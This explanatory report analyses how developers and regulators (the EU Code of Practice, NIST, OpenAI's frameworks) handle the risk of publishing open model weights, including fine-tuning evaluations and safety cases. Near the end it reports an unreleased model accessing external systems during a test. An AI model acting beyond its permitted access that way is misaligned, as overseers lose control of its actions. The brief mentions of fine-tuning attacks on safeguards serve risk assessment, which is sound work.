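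Thinking Machines Lab points out that the risk of releasing a model can also fall over time, as defences improve. A developer that waits can still release the model later, but it cannot undo an early release if defences turn out to be weaker than expected. Other organisations' choices can also affect the outcome. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) study how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, might contribute to a terrorist attack that uses AI.

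### What official rules and company frameworks require

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to evaluations that approximate everything an attacker in its threat model could get out of a model, including by testing a version that almost never refuses and using the best tools available at the time. The tests should also match the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Publishing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new assessment if it might bring the model to a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The gpt-oss study followed this approach.

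The current EU rules are less specific about fine-tuning. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarises one of the Code's appendices, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that "minimize under-elicitation" and match the abilities of potential misusers. Examples include fine-tuning and better prompts and tools. A developer could argue that an open-weight model can't meet this standard without fine-tuning, since potential misusers will be able to fine-tune it, but the summary does not list fine-tuning as a separate duty.

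The Code is more direct about safeguards. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and they must suit the developer's release plans for the model. Suggested measures include keeping the weights private at first and using techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Such techniques would presumably include certificates if anyone could produce useful ones for these models.

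If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These steps would not remove copies of published weights from other people's computers, so nearly all of the protection for an open release must come from the assessment beforehand. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, including the safety margins they used and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A new fine-tuning method that raised a model's scores would be an obvious condition to list.

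Some important open models may fall outside these commitments. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the processors ran at 40% of their peak speed. The presumption would not apply at that level, but a model below the threshold can still be classified as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

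According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding access to a model and ordering a recall. Developers don't have to follow the Code if they show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Federal guidance in the United States is weaker. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, a document from the US standards agency, NIST. The institute described the practices as voluntary in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and Werner (2024) still called the guidance a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. The guidance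 therefore does not oblige any developer to fine-tune a model for harm before publishing it. At the state level, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

OpenAI's and the EU's standards both depend on current practice, since they ask for the best available tools or state-of-the-art methods. A developer can comply by searching for the worst case as well as its peers do, without showing that the search came close to it. If the whole field's methods are weak, every developer can comply and still underestimate the damage.

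In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could argue that even its best closed models were well below High in that area. It will need a different argument for future open models, because being weaker than the best closed model no longer implies being below a danger threshold.

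In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI lists safeguards that include isolating models during research, blocking harmful use and monitoring deployed systems. All three depend on OpenAI controlling the weights.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" for now. These guidelines concern training that a developer runs itself. A safety case for publishing weights would also have to cover training by outsiders, which the developer could neither observe nor stop.
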